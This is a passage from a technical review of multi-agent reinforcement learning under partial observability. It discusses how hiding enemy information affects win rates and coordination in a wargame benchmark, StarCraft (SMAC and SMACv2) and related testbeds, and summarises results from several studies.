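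### When one teammate has seen more than another

The raid does not yet involve teamwork, because a tank that saw the chariot move in the previous step can work out the answer alone. If all three red agents had watched the same enemies since the start of the game, they could all infer the same things and would have nothing to tell each other.

Limited sight makes teammates' knowledge differ. Suppose the red infantry has watched the chariot for ten steps, and the red tank has only just come within view of it. The infantry can infer that the chariot is ready, but the tank cannot tell whether the chariot has just arrived on its hexagon. The tank may remember that the infantry's sight entry for the chariot has been on for ten steps, but that entry does not show whether the chariot moved. Under limited sight, the chariot's stop time therefore passes all three tests.

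When the blue tank stands in concealing terrain 9 hexagons from the red tank, the red tank does not receive the blue tank's position and so cannot work out that blue can see it. A red infantry unit within 5 hexagons of the blue tank does receive the position and can calculate that blue can see the red tank. Knowing this would help the red tank before it drives into range.

In both cases, the agents must pass on the fact through their actions. If agents always receive their teammates' data, the red tank sees the infantry's hexagon, stop time and reload timer. It can notice when the infantry fires, and can often tell which enemy was hit from the drop in health if it can see the target. Trained agents could use such cues, though we can't tell from the rules alone whether they would learn to.

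### Two shooters and one fact

The effect of hiding an enemy attribute can depend heavily on which agents know it, as in this example. Two agents face two enemies, one with 2 health points and the other with 4, and each enemy is equally likely to be the weak one. Each agent fires one shot at an enemy of its choice, removing 1 point. The team scores 1 if it destroys an enemy, so both agents have to shoot the weak one. The example hides health, although the wargame itself shows it.

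| Who sees the health | What the agents do | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both shoot the weak enemy | 1 |
| Neither | Both always shoot the left enemy | 1/2 |
| Neither | Each picks an enemy at random | 1/4 |
| One, with no way to signal | The informed agent shoots the weak enemy, the other shoots left | 1/2 |
| One, and the other shoots a turn later | The second agent copies the first | 1 |

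If neither agent sees the enemies' health, a convention such as "always shoot left" makes both shoot the same enemy, which is the weak one half the time. Without a convention, each agent picks at random, and the probability that both pick the weak enemy is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The convention therefore doubles their score, even though neither agent knows which enemy is weak.

Telling only one agent which enemy is weak does not improve on the convention. The other agent has seen nothing that indicates which enemy is weak, so whichever one it picks, it is right half the time. When it is wrong, the informed agent cannot destroy the weak enemy alone. The score rises to 1 only if the uninformed agent can wait, see where the informed one shoots and copy it. In a real fight, this delay gives the enemy an extra turn to shoot back.

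Learning to watch and copy teammates is difficult even where it would solve the problem. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Pritz and Leung, 2025) tested a larger version of this situation. Ten agents start in the middle of a honeycomb-shaped field with rewards in its six corners. Two corners are worth more than the others, and agents earn a bonus for arriving at the same corner. Only two of the agents know which corners are better, and the other eight would have to infer it from how those two move.

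All three learning methods that Pritz and Leung tried did poorly. Their own method first trains a model to guess the hidden state from data in which agents move at random. The informed agents' movements reveal nothing in such data, so the model cannot learn to read them. The two methods without this step did not learn to follow the informed agents either. Following an informed agent helps only once that agent heads for the better corner, and heading there earns the bonus only if the others follow. This circularity probably affects other learning methods too.

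Some game designers create this situation on purpose. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) modifies a cooperative cooking game in which both cooks could see everything, and includes kitchens where one cook has to demonstrate the recipe to the other. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses one of these kitchens to test agents that also share where they are directing their attention. A cook receives information about its partner's attention only for the part of the kitchen it can see itself, because otherwise the signal could reveal the recipe.

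*MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice in a combat game with teams of up to five. By default, each agent receives its living teammates' sensor data along with its own. In the two-shooter example with one informed agent, this would inform both agents and raise the score from 1/2 to 1 without any need to signal. The wargame's link between teammates shares less because it leaves out the enemy's position.

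### The value of a fact depends on who else knows it

In the two-shooter example, showing the health to the first agent is worth nothing if the second agent cannot see it or watch the first agent, and half a point if the second agent already knows it. *Knowing What Others Know*, an economics paper by Hellwig and Veldkamp, finds the same pattern in games where many players first choose what information to acquire. Players who want to do what others do also want to know what others know, while players who do better by acting differently prefer to have different information.

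A change to the example shows the second pattern. Suppose there are three enemies, one with 1 health point and two with 4, so one shot at the weakest enemy is enough. If neither agent sees the enemies' health, they should shoot different enemies, and they succeed with probability 2/3. If one agent sees it, the team always succeeds. Showing it to the first agent therefore raises the probability of success by 1/3, and showing it to the second adds nothing. In the original example, showing it to the first agent adds nothing and showing it to the second adds 1/2.

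The hidden attributes in POAC can matter to a single agent or to several agents that must act together. A tank that raids alone benefits from knowing the chariot's stop time even if no teammate knows it. If the raid is worthwhile only when the tank and the infantry attack together, the infantry must also know the stop time, or at least see the tank attack in time to join it.

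## How much does hiding enemy information cost in win rate?

To measure how much hiding an attribute lowers the win rate, a researcher has to train two teams the same way, one that observes the attribute and one that does not, and compare how often they win. Nobody appears to have done this for the facts that the wargame hides, such as an enemy's stop time. In StarCraft combat, researchers have withheld other information, from a single number per enemy to the whole observation. The effect ranges from no drop in win rate to the loss of nearly every win, and it depends more on which facts they withheld and in which game than on how much they withheld.

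### Withholding the whole observation

In the most extreme experiment, Ellis and colleagues compared blind agents on SMAC with teams that received the usual observation plus the time step. They tried MAPPO first, then QMIX on the maps that blind MAPPO had not fully solved. Both kinds of team had the global state during training, and each result comes from three training runs. The names in the table are StarCraft unit types.

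| How the blind agents did | SMAC maps |
|---|---|
| MAPPO won as often as with full observations | 2 stalkers and 3 zealots a side; 3 stalkers and 5 zealots a side; the same with a colossus added; banelings and zerglings on both sides |
| High win rate, but clearly below the sighted team's | 8 marines against 9; 27 marines against 30 |
| MAPPO learned nothing, QMIX did well | 2 colossi against 64 zerglings |
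| Neither learned a good policy | 5 marines against 6; 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots; 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6; 6 zealots against 24 zerglings in a corridor |

On the maps in the first row, hiding all enemy information costs nothing.

Besides the clock, the blind agents had one other source of information, the action mask, which showed them when an enemy was within shooting range. Without it, they might have won less often, particularly on the maps in the middle two rows.

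On SMACv2, which randomises teams and starting positions, the blind agents failed in every scenario. After the same 10 million steps of training, sighted teams won roughly half their games when the sides were equal in number and very few when 20 units faced 23. The random starting positions caused much of the difficulty. When Ellis and colleagues fixed them again in the five-a-side games, MAPPO won close to 100 per cent.

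A low win rate on SMACv2 is weak evidence that the agents lack information, because they may instead have too many different battles to learn. In the same tests, MAPPO teams without memory did significantly worse but still learned reasonable policies.

### Withholding one kind of fact at a time

Ellis and colleagues also tried to find out which parts of the observation matter. They used already trained QMIX teams rather than training new ones, and tested how well a second network could reproduce the teams' Q-values when some of the input was missing.

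For each map, the researchers used three trained QMIX teams and recorded 8,192 games to train the second network and 4,096 to test it. The second network had the same structure as the original and learned to predict the Q-value that the original team assigned to its joint action. The researchers replaced one group of numbers with zeros in both the observations and the global state, so no part of the second network could use it. If the predictions are still good, the missing numbers either have little effect on the Q-value or can be inferred from the rest of the input.

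In the five-a-side Protoss games of SMACv2 (Protoss is one of StarCraft's three armies), the average Q-value was 8.4. A network with the complete input had a root-mean-square error of about 0.50, or 6.0 per cent of that average. The error rose to 0.69 (8.2 per cent) without enemy health and to 1.5 (17.9 per cent) without any of the features, increases of 2.2 and 11.9 percentage points.

| Map | Error with full input | Error with everything hidden | Added by hiding everything | Added by hiding enemy health | Added by hiding enemy position |
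|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SMAC** | | | | | |
| 27 marines against 30 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 8 marines against 9 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Corridor | 3.7 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 1.8 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 5.2 | 12 | 7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
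| 5 marines against 6 | 14 | 21 | 7.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| **SMACv2, five a side** | | | | | |
| Protoss | 6.0 | 17.9 | 11.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Terran | 9.5 | 24.3 | 14.8 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Zerg | 15.7 | 33 | 17.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

(All figures are percentages of the average Q-value. Differences of a few tenths are within the noise, which is how hiding enemy health can appear to do more harm than hiding everything in the first row.)

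The timestep alone predicts the Q-values to within about 10 per cent on most SMAC maps. On SMACv2, hiding all enemy information adds at least 11.9 points of error, more than on any SMAC map. Ellis and colleagues conclude that enemy health is the most important single feature. The SMACv2 results clearly support this, since hiding health adds 1.5 to 4 times as much error as hiding position. On the original SMAC, the ranking of features varies from map to map.

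A large added error does not always mean that a team plays badly without enemy information. The map with two colossi and 64 zerglings has the third-largest added error among the SMAC maps in the table, yet a blind QMIX team plays it well. SMAC rewards a team for damage, kills and victory, so the enemy's remaining health is close to a measure of the reward still to come. A network without that information will misjudge how well the battle is going, but the best move may still be the same, such as shooting the nearest zerglings. So the regression shows which facts a Q-value depends on, but a fact can matter a great deal for the Q-value without affecting an agent's choice.

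The experiment also covers only information that StarCraft agents normally see. No mask hid enemy type alone, and none could hide enemy reload timers because SMAC doesn't give them to agents. The two enemy features in the table, health and position, are both among the five numbers that the wargame reveals.

### Shortening sight

Shortening agents' sight range in StarCraft lowers their win rate surprisingly little. In *GlobeDiff*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary MAPPO teams in SMACv2 with the sight range cut from 9 to 3, which shrank the area each unit could see to a ninth. The win rate fell by three percentage points.

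Yang and colleagues explain that the shorter observations still contain enough information. The enemy's behaviour probably helps. In SMAC the two sides start close together, and Ellis and colleagues noticed that the scripted enemy tends to chase the agents' units aggressively, so even an agent that can see only a short distance will soon have enemies in view. The action mask may matter too. If it stayed in place and a unit could shoot further than it could see, the mask would have shown which enemies were in range before they came into view.

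Neither explanation applies to the wargame. One of its scripted opponents waits in ambush near cover, and an agent that drives towards it without knowing it is there may be hit several times without firing back. Limited sight could easily lower the win rate there by more than 0.03.

### Removing type and health

Because shorter sight made so little difference, Yang and colleagues built harder versions of both benchmarks by removing the enemy's type and health from every observation. These versions are called SMAC-v1 (PO) and SMAC-v2 (PO), for partial observability. Type and health are hidden attributes in them, like the timers in the wargame.

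The table shows win rates for three teams, averaged over three training runs. The first team uses ordinary MAPPO. The second uses MAPPO with networks of about 14 million parameters, to match the third team's capacity. The third adds GlobeDiff, which uses a generative model to reconstruct the global state from what the agents observe.

| Map, with enemy type and health hidden | MAPPO | MAPPO, larger network | GlobeDiff |
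|---|---|---|---|
| **SMACv2** | | | |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Terran, 10 against 11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| **SMAC** | | | |
| Mixed infantry and medics, outnumbered (MMM2) | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
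| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

The MAPPO win rates are low on every map. On the maps with equal numbers, they lie between 0.13 and 0.22, while Ellis and colleagues reported roughly even results on maps of this kind with type and health visible. At face value, hiding the two attributes cuts the win rate by more than half. But the two groups used different code and tuning, and Yang and colleagues did not report results for the same MAPPO team with type and health visible. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, though it is unlikely to be as small as the 0.03 drop for shorter sight.

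The map with hydralisks and zealots shows the effect of hiding health most clearly, because all eight enemies are zealots and agents lose nothing when enemy type is hidden too. MAPPO wins 12 per cent of games there. Without health, an agent cannot tell which zealot is nearly dead. It can count its own hits but has to guess how many its teammates have landed, which makes focus fire difficult.

The GlobeDiff column shows that agents can recover part of this loss. On the three SMAC maps, the agents with GlobeDiff use only their own recent observations, so they have no more data than the MAPPO agents, yet they win 47 per cent of games against the zealots. Much of the loss there therefore comes from the difficulty of learning to infer the missing facts from observations that contain useful evidence about them. The comparison is less fair on the SMACv2 maps, where the agents with GlobeDiff also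 receive their teammates' observations during play.

Yang and colleagues hid an enemy's type and health, exactly the information the wargame shows. Their results can't be used to estimate how hiding stop times or fields of view affects win rate.

### Letting one agent see each enemy

The experiments on enemy type and health hide the same information from every agent. The Extended Partial Observability challenge, the harder mode of SMACv2, instead gives each enemy's data to only some agents.

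The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when in range. At that moment, the simulator makes one random draw for each teammate, who with probability *p* can also see the enemy when in range. If two agents spot an enemy in the same step, the simulator randomly picks one as the first spotter. A teammate whose draw fails cannot see that enemy for the rest of the game, even at point-blank range, unless the first spotter dies. In that case, the next agent to come within range becomes the first spotter, and the simulator draws again for the others.

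With *p* = 1, agents have normal sight. With *p* = 0, the recommended setting, exactly one agent can see each enemy at a time. The challenge has six agents fighting five enemies, so while all six are alive, at least one sees no enemy. With *p* = 0.5, an average of 3.5 of the six agents can see a given enemy, and there is about a 3 per cent chance that all six can.

Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO on one map for each of StarCraft's three armies, with three runs per setting. At *p* = 1 the teams came close to solving some of the maps, and at *p* = 0 they struggled to reach even modest win rates. The results at *p* = 0.5 were close to those at *p* = 0, although agents at *p* = 0.5 see more than half of what they would normally see. Focus fire needs several agents to agree on one target, so it may break down well before most of them lose sight of it. QMIX's win rate fell less than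 MAPPO's from *p* = 1 to *p* = 0, which Ellis and colleagues tentatively attribute to QMIX making better use of the global state in training.

Two details of the design had a large effect on the measured cost:

- **The action mask.** With the mask in place, there was little difference between *p* = 1 and *p* = 0. Besides revealing which enemies are in range, a mask lets a policy put heavy weight on attacking, since the simulator will only carry out the attack when it is legal. Without the mask, an illegal attack wastes the agent's step.
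- **The number of agents.** With five agents against five enemies, the gap was smaller. Ellis and colleagues think that those teams were too busy with basic problems for the choice of target to matter much. A sixth agent made the game easier and the gap wider.

Hiding the same enemy information can lower win rate a little or a lot, depending on the rest of the game. Win rate can't fall much if the team would lose anyway, and it may also hold steady if the team wins easily enough not to need the information.

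It is also unclear whether the gap measures information alone. Ellis and colleagues describe *p* = 0 at one point as the setting in which only the first agent to see an enemy can target it. If the simulator enforces this, the other agents can neither see nor shoot that enemy. Focus fire would then be impossible while the spotter lives, and signalling could not restore the win rate to its level at *p* = 1.

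### The results on POAC

Both wargame benchmarks include baseline results, all from agents that don't see the 27 hidden numbers. In the 2021 paper, Yao and colleagues trained five algorithms on POAC's six scenarios, including QMIX and a version of Q-learning in which each agent learns independently. They paused training every 10,000 steps to play 32 test games.

Most of the learning teams did well against the opponent that rushes to the centre, but almost none did well against the ambusher or the opponent that uses guided shots. Results got worse as the maps got larger, and no algorithm won more than 10 per cent of its games in scenario 5, the largest. In replays of the failures, the agents moved back and forth on the same spot. In a successful game, the red agents went forward to meet the enemy, concentrated their fire on a single operator and withdrew to where they had started. Almost all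 the algorithms also learned to use guided shots on the smaller maps. Yao and colleagues reported the best training runs rather than the average, so a typical run probably did worse.

Yao and colleagues also had the scripted opponents play one another. In scenario 5, the ambusher playing red beat the rushing opponent in 78 per cent of 32 games, so simple rules can win on this map. Yao and colleagues do not specify whether the scripts play with the same restricted observations as the agents or can read the full state. If the scripts' observations are restricted, the hidden fields cannot be what keeps the learning teams below 10 per cent, and the problem is the learning. The comparison proves much less if the scripts can read the full state.

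### The results on the WarGame Challenge

For the 2023 benchmark, Yao and colleagues published results for QMIX only. Scenario 0 has a small open map, scenario 1 a medium map with concealing terrain and scenario 2 a large map with concealing terrain. They present the learning curves as graphs and describe them in words:

| Variant | Scenario 0 | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, red | good | good against the rusher, poor against the ambusher | poor |
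| Standard, blue | good | good | poor |
| Asynchronous (POAC) | good | better against the rusher than the ambusher | poor |
| Splitting and merging operators, red | poor | good | good |
| Five against three, larger side | wins every game | wins every game | wins every game |
| Five against three, smaller side | poor | improves with training | poor |
| Highly random shots | poor | good | very poor |

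The most informative comparison is between the standard and asynchronous variants, because an enemy's timers matter only in the asynchronous one. QMIX succeeds and fails on the same maps in both. Its poor results on the large map of the standard variant must have a cause other than the timers, such as the distances, the concealing terrain, limited sight or perhaps the hidden fields of view. Because the results are described in words, a moderate difference between the two variants might not show, but there is no sign that the timers determine who wins.

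Scenario 0 gives a rough limit on how much hiding enemy information can lower the win rate. Its map is small and has no cover, so there is little fog, but the simulator still withholds every hidden attribute. QMIX wins most of its games there in both the standard and asynchronous variants, so seeing those attributes could only help it win the few games it doesn't already win. This limit applies only to the two scripted opponents. A stronger opponent could exploit the team's missing information in ways these scripts don't.

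On the harder maps no such limit exists, and the win rate is harder to interpret. A team must finish with more health than its opponent to win, so a draw counts the same as a defeat. When Yao and colleagues had the ambusher play against itself on the large standard map, red won 5 of 100 games, and the games lasted 599 steps on average, the full length. Two sides that both wait in cover may never fire a shot, so many of these games were probably draws. A learning team with a low win rate against the ambusher may likewise have failed to find its enemy rather than lost to it. It would help if studies of hidden information reported wins, draws and losses separately.

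No one has measured how much the wargame's own hiding rules affect win rate. Neither paper includes a run in which the same agents receive the enemy's timers, field of view and list of targets. The simulator already computes these fields for the global state, so the experiment would take little compute by the standards of the field, where one training run took Yao and colleagues 36 to 40 hours on a single graphics card. Later work on POAC has taken a different direction, with Liang and colleagues comparing ways of dividing credit for the team's reward among agents whose actions take different lengths of time.

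### When a compressed view beats a full one

Revealing the fields can make a team do worse if it has to learn from a limited number of games. The clearest example is *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay* (Black and Darken, 2024), which compares two ways of presenting the same battle to a learning agent in the Atlatl combat simulation.

The global view consists of 18 grids the size of the board. One marks the unit whose turn it is to move, and others show features such as the health of each side's units, the unit types and the terrain. There is no fog of war, so this view includes every enemy on the board.

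The local view always has 18 grids of 7 × 7 cells, centred on the unit that is about to move. The inner 5 × 5 cells show the unit's surroundings in full detail. The 24 cells around the edge summarise the rest of the board, each covering a sector of 15 degrees. For each sector, the program multiplies every entry by a weight based on distance, adds up the results and caps the sum at 1. The weight is 1 up to a distance of 3, then falls linearly to 0.1 at a distance of 7.

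Capping the total at 1 loses information. Two full-strength enemies in the same sector at distance 5 each have a weight of 0.55, so their total of 1.1 is cut to 1. A single full-strength enemy at distance 3 also gives 1, so the agent cannot use the health grid to distinguish one nearby enemy from two that are further away.

Black and Darken trained a network on each view for 10 million steps, on boards from 3 × 3 to 12 × 12 with random units and one city. The opponent was a script. They then played 100,000 test games for each board size and view. The score is damage inflicted minus damage suffered, plus points for holding the city. A negative score means the opponent did better. The table also includes results for the script playing against itself and for an agent that moves at random.

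| Board | Local view | Global view | Script | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 181 | 32 | 50 | −340 |
| 4 × 4 | 228 | −204 | 97 | −466 |
| 5 × 5 | 225 | −489 | 124 | −629 |
| 6 × 6 | 88 | −654 | 125 | −724 |
| 8 × 8 | −395 | −886 | 131 | −948 |
| 12 × 12 | −909 | −1,307 | 129 | −1,365 |

The agent with the local view did better than the agent with the global view on every board. It also beat the scripted player on boards up to 5 × 5, but the scripted player was better from 6 × 6 up. As the boards grew, the agent with the global view soon played little better than one that moved at random.

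Black and Darken had expected the global view to do better on the smallest boards, where there is least to compress. They suggest that the local view helps because it is always centred on the moving unit. An enemy directly ahead then appears in the same cell wherever the unit stands, so the agent can apply what it learns in one part of the board to the others. The result on the 3 × 3 board supports this explanation. Every hexagon there is within two rows and two columns of the moving unit, so the local view shows the whole board in detail. It uses 882 numbers to the global view's 162, but both contain the same facts, so the local view's advantage must come from how it arranges them. On the larger boards, compression could also contribute, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

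The experiment had no team whose members saw different things, because a single network controlled one unit at a time. Black and Darken used one learning algorithm and a fixed amount of training, and they expect the local agent to keep up with the script on larger boards if it trains for longer. They report the variation between games but not between training runs. Black's doctoral dissertation, *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), later combined the local view with a hierarchy of learned commanders and subordinates, but the first tests of that hierarchy showed no improvement.

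In StarCraft, Yang and colleagues also tried giving each MAPPO agent the observations of all its teammates, with enemy type and health still hidden. On some SMACv2 maps, these agents did worse than agents with only their own observations. The added observations contained useful information, but the network had to find it among many other numbers.

In the wargame, most of the hidden numbers record whom each enemy can see and attack, which an agent could in principle calculate for an enemy in view. If a team won more often with these numbers revealed, it might be because, as on the 3 × 3 board, the agents had much the same facts in a form that is easier to learn from.

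## How do agents coordinate when they know their teammates well and the enemy poorly?

The wargame withholds nine of the fourteen numbers about each enemy but, on the likelier reading of its rules, gives every agent all fourteen about each teammate. These include the attack field, which shows the enemies that the teammate can attack. With this data, three agents can focus their fire without exchanging a message, provided each of them applies the same rule:

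1. Choose the enemy that the most red operators can attack.
2. If several enemies tie, choose the one with the least health.
3. If they still tie, choose the one with the lowest id.

### A shared rule for choosing a target

Suppose the blue tank (id 1) has 6.4 health points left, the blue chariot (id 2) has 3.5 and the blue infantry (id 3) has all 7. All three red operators are ready to fire. Each of them can attack the blue tank and the blue chariot, but only the red chariot is close enough to attack the blue infantry, so the numbers of possible attackers are 3, 3 and 1. The blue tank and the blue chariot tie, and each red agent picks the chariot because it has less health. All three shots must hit to destroy it in one step, taking off 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 3.5 points. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39 per cent.

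Now the blue chariot drives into concealing terrain, where operators can see it only from within 5 hexagons. The red tank and the red chariot are 2 hexagons away, but the red infantry is 6 away and loses sight of it. If the agents still receive each other's attack fields, the blue chariot's count drops to 2 in all three observations, and all three agents switch to the blue tank, even though it is healthier.

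The rule fails if the red tank's agent also lacks the infantry's data. This would happen if the limit on sight applied to teammates too and the tank and infantry were 8 hexagons apart. The tank's agent then counts only itself and the red chariot, finds two attackers for each blue vehicle, settles the tie by health and shoots the blue chariot. Its teammates have all three attack fields, count three attackers for the blue tank and shoot the tank instead.

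| Situation | Red tank shoots | Red chariot shoots | Red infantry shoots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All see the blue chariot | blue chariot | blue chariot | blue chariot |
| The infantry cannot see it, and all agents know this | blue tank | blue tank | blue tank |
| The infantry cannot see it, and the tank's agent does not know this | blue chariot | blue tank | blue tank |

One agent's blind spot splits the team's fire only because a teammate doesn't know about it. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) treats common knowledge as the condition for coordinating without messages. A fact is common knowledge in a group if every member knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Each agent can compute the same joint plan from such facts. In StarCraft, two units that see each other can work out which other units they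 both see, and their data on those units are common knowledge. A unit that sees two teammates who cannot see it shares no common knowledge with them.

The wargame makes coordination easier if teammates' data always arrive. The sight field shows which enemies each teammate sees, so an agent can tell which of its enemy data a teammate also has. But this covers only the five numbers that the simulator reveals, not what a teammate has worked out by watching. If the team's rule were to shoot first at enemies that are ready to fire, a red infantry unit that has watched a chariot stand still could pick a different target from a red tank that has only just seen the chariot.

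Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that agents often have to ignore useful information in their own observations, because acting on it would make them less predictable to their teammates. Hiding an enemy's stop time can therefore do harm even when one agent infers it correctly, since that agent may be unable to act on it without breaking the team's agreement.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues built a learning algorithm around common knowledge. One policy divides the team into pairs, using only what the whole team commonly knows. For each pair, another policy uses what those two agents commonly know either to pick an action for both or to let each decide from its own observations. They first tested the algorithm on a two-agent game in which a coin toss selects one of two payoff tables and each agent has a 75 per cent chance of seeing which. When none of this information was common knowledge,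 the algorithm did as well as agents that learn independently. When some of it was, the algorithm did better than those agents, and when all of it was, it matched a central controller that has both agents' observations.

The StarCraft tests used three SMAC maps with equal sides, including one with three marines against three, where the main task is to focus fire. The algorithm learned faster than QMIX and ended at a similar win rate. It also beat a method that had the same kind of critic but didn't use common knowledge. The learned policies almost always chose joint actions for a pair of agents when the pair had much common knowledge.

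Fixed targeting rules are also a common baseline in StarCraft research. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) compares learned policies with a hand-written rule that makes units run into range and then attack one enemy at a time until it dies. Units can follow a rule like this without enemy timers, as long as they agree on the order of targets.

### What trained teams did in POAC

POAC's agents receive no targeting rule and have to find their own way to coordinate. Yao and colleagues took their replays from scenarios 4 and 5, where all the algorithms did badly. They read the successful one, in which the red team concentrated its fire and withdrew, as a sign that the agents had learned to use vision, and the back-and-forth movement in the failed one as a sign that they had learned no effective strategy. (The text of the paper gives the two cases in the opposite order from the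 pictures, but the captions are clear.)

Yao and colleagues suggest that guided shooting, which almost all the algorithms learned on the smaller maps, may explain the rise in win rates. Guided shots suit a team that knows itself better than its enemy. Infantry is hard to see, so it can hide and look for targets, while the chariot does the most damage to vehicles. Both must stand still for two steps before they fire, and each agent can tell from its partner's stop time when the partner will be ready, without using the enemy's timers. One scripted opponent uses the same idea, keeping its chariot and infantry near cover while its tank goes forward to draw fire.

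These are the researchers' interpretations of a few replays they selected, and they did not count how often each behaviour occurred. Operators that all shoot the same enemy may be coordinating, or it may be the only enemy in range. The back-and-forth movement also has several possible explanations. A team that never meets the enemy gets a reward of zero, which is better than fighting and losing, so agents facing an opponent that waits in ambush could learn to stay away without being confused.

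### Measuring coordination

Tessera and colleagues tried to replace such impressions with measurements in their 2026 study of 37 scenarios. Most of their measures use mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a tank is equally likely to shoot left or right, the entropy of its action is 1 bit. The mutual information between its observation and its action is also 1 bit if the observation always determines which way it shoots, and 0 if the observation is irrelevant. I(X; Y | Z) is the information that X gives about Y beyond what Z already gives.

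In the formulas below, *i* and *j* are two teammates, *a* is an action, *o* is the current observation, and *h* is the history before it. J is the average total reward in test games.

| Measure | Formula | What a positive value means |
|---|---|---|
| Memory gap | J(with memory) − J(without memory) | Memory improves the result |
| History-action relevance | I(hᵢ; aᵢ \| oᵢ) | The agent's past helps to predict its action, beyond what it sees now |
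| Private information flow | I(hᵢ, oᵢ; aⱼ \| hⱼ, oⱼ) | One agent's information helps to predict a teammate's action, beyond the teammate's own information |
| Action coupling | I(aᵢ; aⱼ \| oᵢ, oⱼ) | Two agents' simultaneous actions are linked in a way their current observations do not explain |
| Directed action information | average over time of I(hᵢ; aⱼ \| hⱼ) | One agent's past helps to predict what a teammate does next, beyond the teammate's own past |

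Tessera and colleagues divide each information measure by the uncertainty that remains in the action, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

These measures can miss coordination that agents achieve by reading the same data, which full knowledge of teammates makes possible. A team that always follows the shared targeting rule focuses its fire at every step, but each agent's current observation fully determines its action, so history-action relevance, private information flow and action coupling are all zero. Directed action information could be positive, because a teammate's past movements help to predict what the agent will see next.

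Tessera and colleagues trained each kind of team ten times. For the memory gap, they required a statistically significant advantage. For the other measures, they shuffled each agent's actions within each game, recomputed the measure and counted a property as present if the original value exceeded the shuffled average. They took the highest value over all agents and all four combinations of algorithm and memory. Findings that a property is absent are therefore fairly strong, but findings that one is present are weaker, because the shuffled average is easy to exceed and each scenario had many chances to exceed it.

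### Results on 37 scenarios

The table shows how many scenarios had each property. The particle environments are simple tasks in which agents move as points on a plane. In MaBrax, agents each control part of one robot's body. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other clues.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed action information |
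|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, maps modelled on SMAC | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, maps modelled on SMACv2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

The agents' actions depended on their history in all 37 scenarios, including the 21 where memory did not reliably improve the result, so trained networks evidently carry information forward whether or not it helps them. The clearest check on private information flow comes from comparing Overcooked with OvercookedV2. Such flow was rare in Overcooked, where both cooks see everything, and common in OvercookedV2.

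In SMAX games with random teams, the advantage of memory shrank as the teams grew, from 0.46 points of reward with 5 units a side to 0.40 with 10 and 0.21 with 20. None of these three maps showed action coupling, but two showed directed action information. Tessera and colleagues suggest that such fights depend more on units positioning themselves one after another than on simultaneous action.

The values are small. For IPPO teams with memory in the random five-a-side games, the current observation accounted for 33 per cent of the uncertainty in an agent's action. Memory accounted for 9 per cent of what remained, private information flow and directed action information were both 8 per cent, and action coupling was 1 per cent. For MAPPO teams with memory on the map with five marines against six, the current observation accounted for 58 per cent. Most of these agents' predictable behaviour follows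 from what they see at that moment, which in SMAX includes the enemies' reload timers. These measurements might be quite different in the wargame, where agents cannot see those timers.

Tessera and colleagues also compared three particle tasks to see how the structure of the observations affects behaviour, using MAPPO throughout.

- **Simple Reference.** Two agents each have to reach a goal that only the partner can see, and they have a communication channel of ten numbers. History-action relevance was the lowest of the three tasks, at about 0.06, because the partner can repeat the information at every step.
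- **Speaker-Listener.** One agent sees the goal but cannot move, and the other can move but does not see the goal. The only link between them is a channel of three numbers. Directed action information was the highest of the three, at more than 0.15. Memory also helped most here.
- **Simple Spread.** Agents must each cover a different landmark and have no channel at all. History-action relevance and private information flow were the highest of the three.

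The comparison suggests that agents form closer links over time when information has to pass through a bottleneck. But the tasks also differ in their goals and rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect. The right comparison for the wargame's hidden fields would vary only what agents observe within one task, which Tessera and colleagues didn't do. The wargame's sight and attack fields most resemble the narrow channel in Speaker-Listener, because an agent learns from them which enemy a teammate has found but not where it is.

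### Conventions in place of inference

A team can also do well without inferring anything about the hidden state. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) argue that agents trained together often do this by settling on a convention instead of reconstructing a Markov state. A Markov state contains everything needed to predict the future. An agent with partial sight would have to reconstruct it from its history, including a guess about what its teammates will do.

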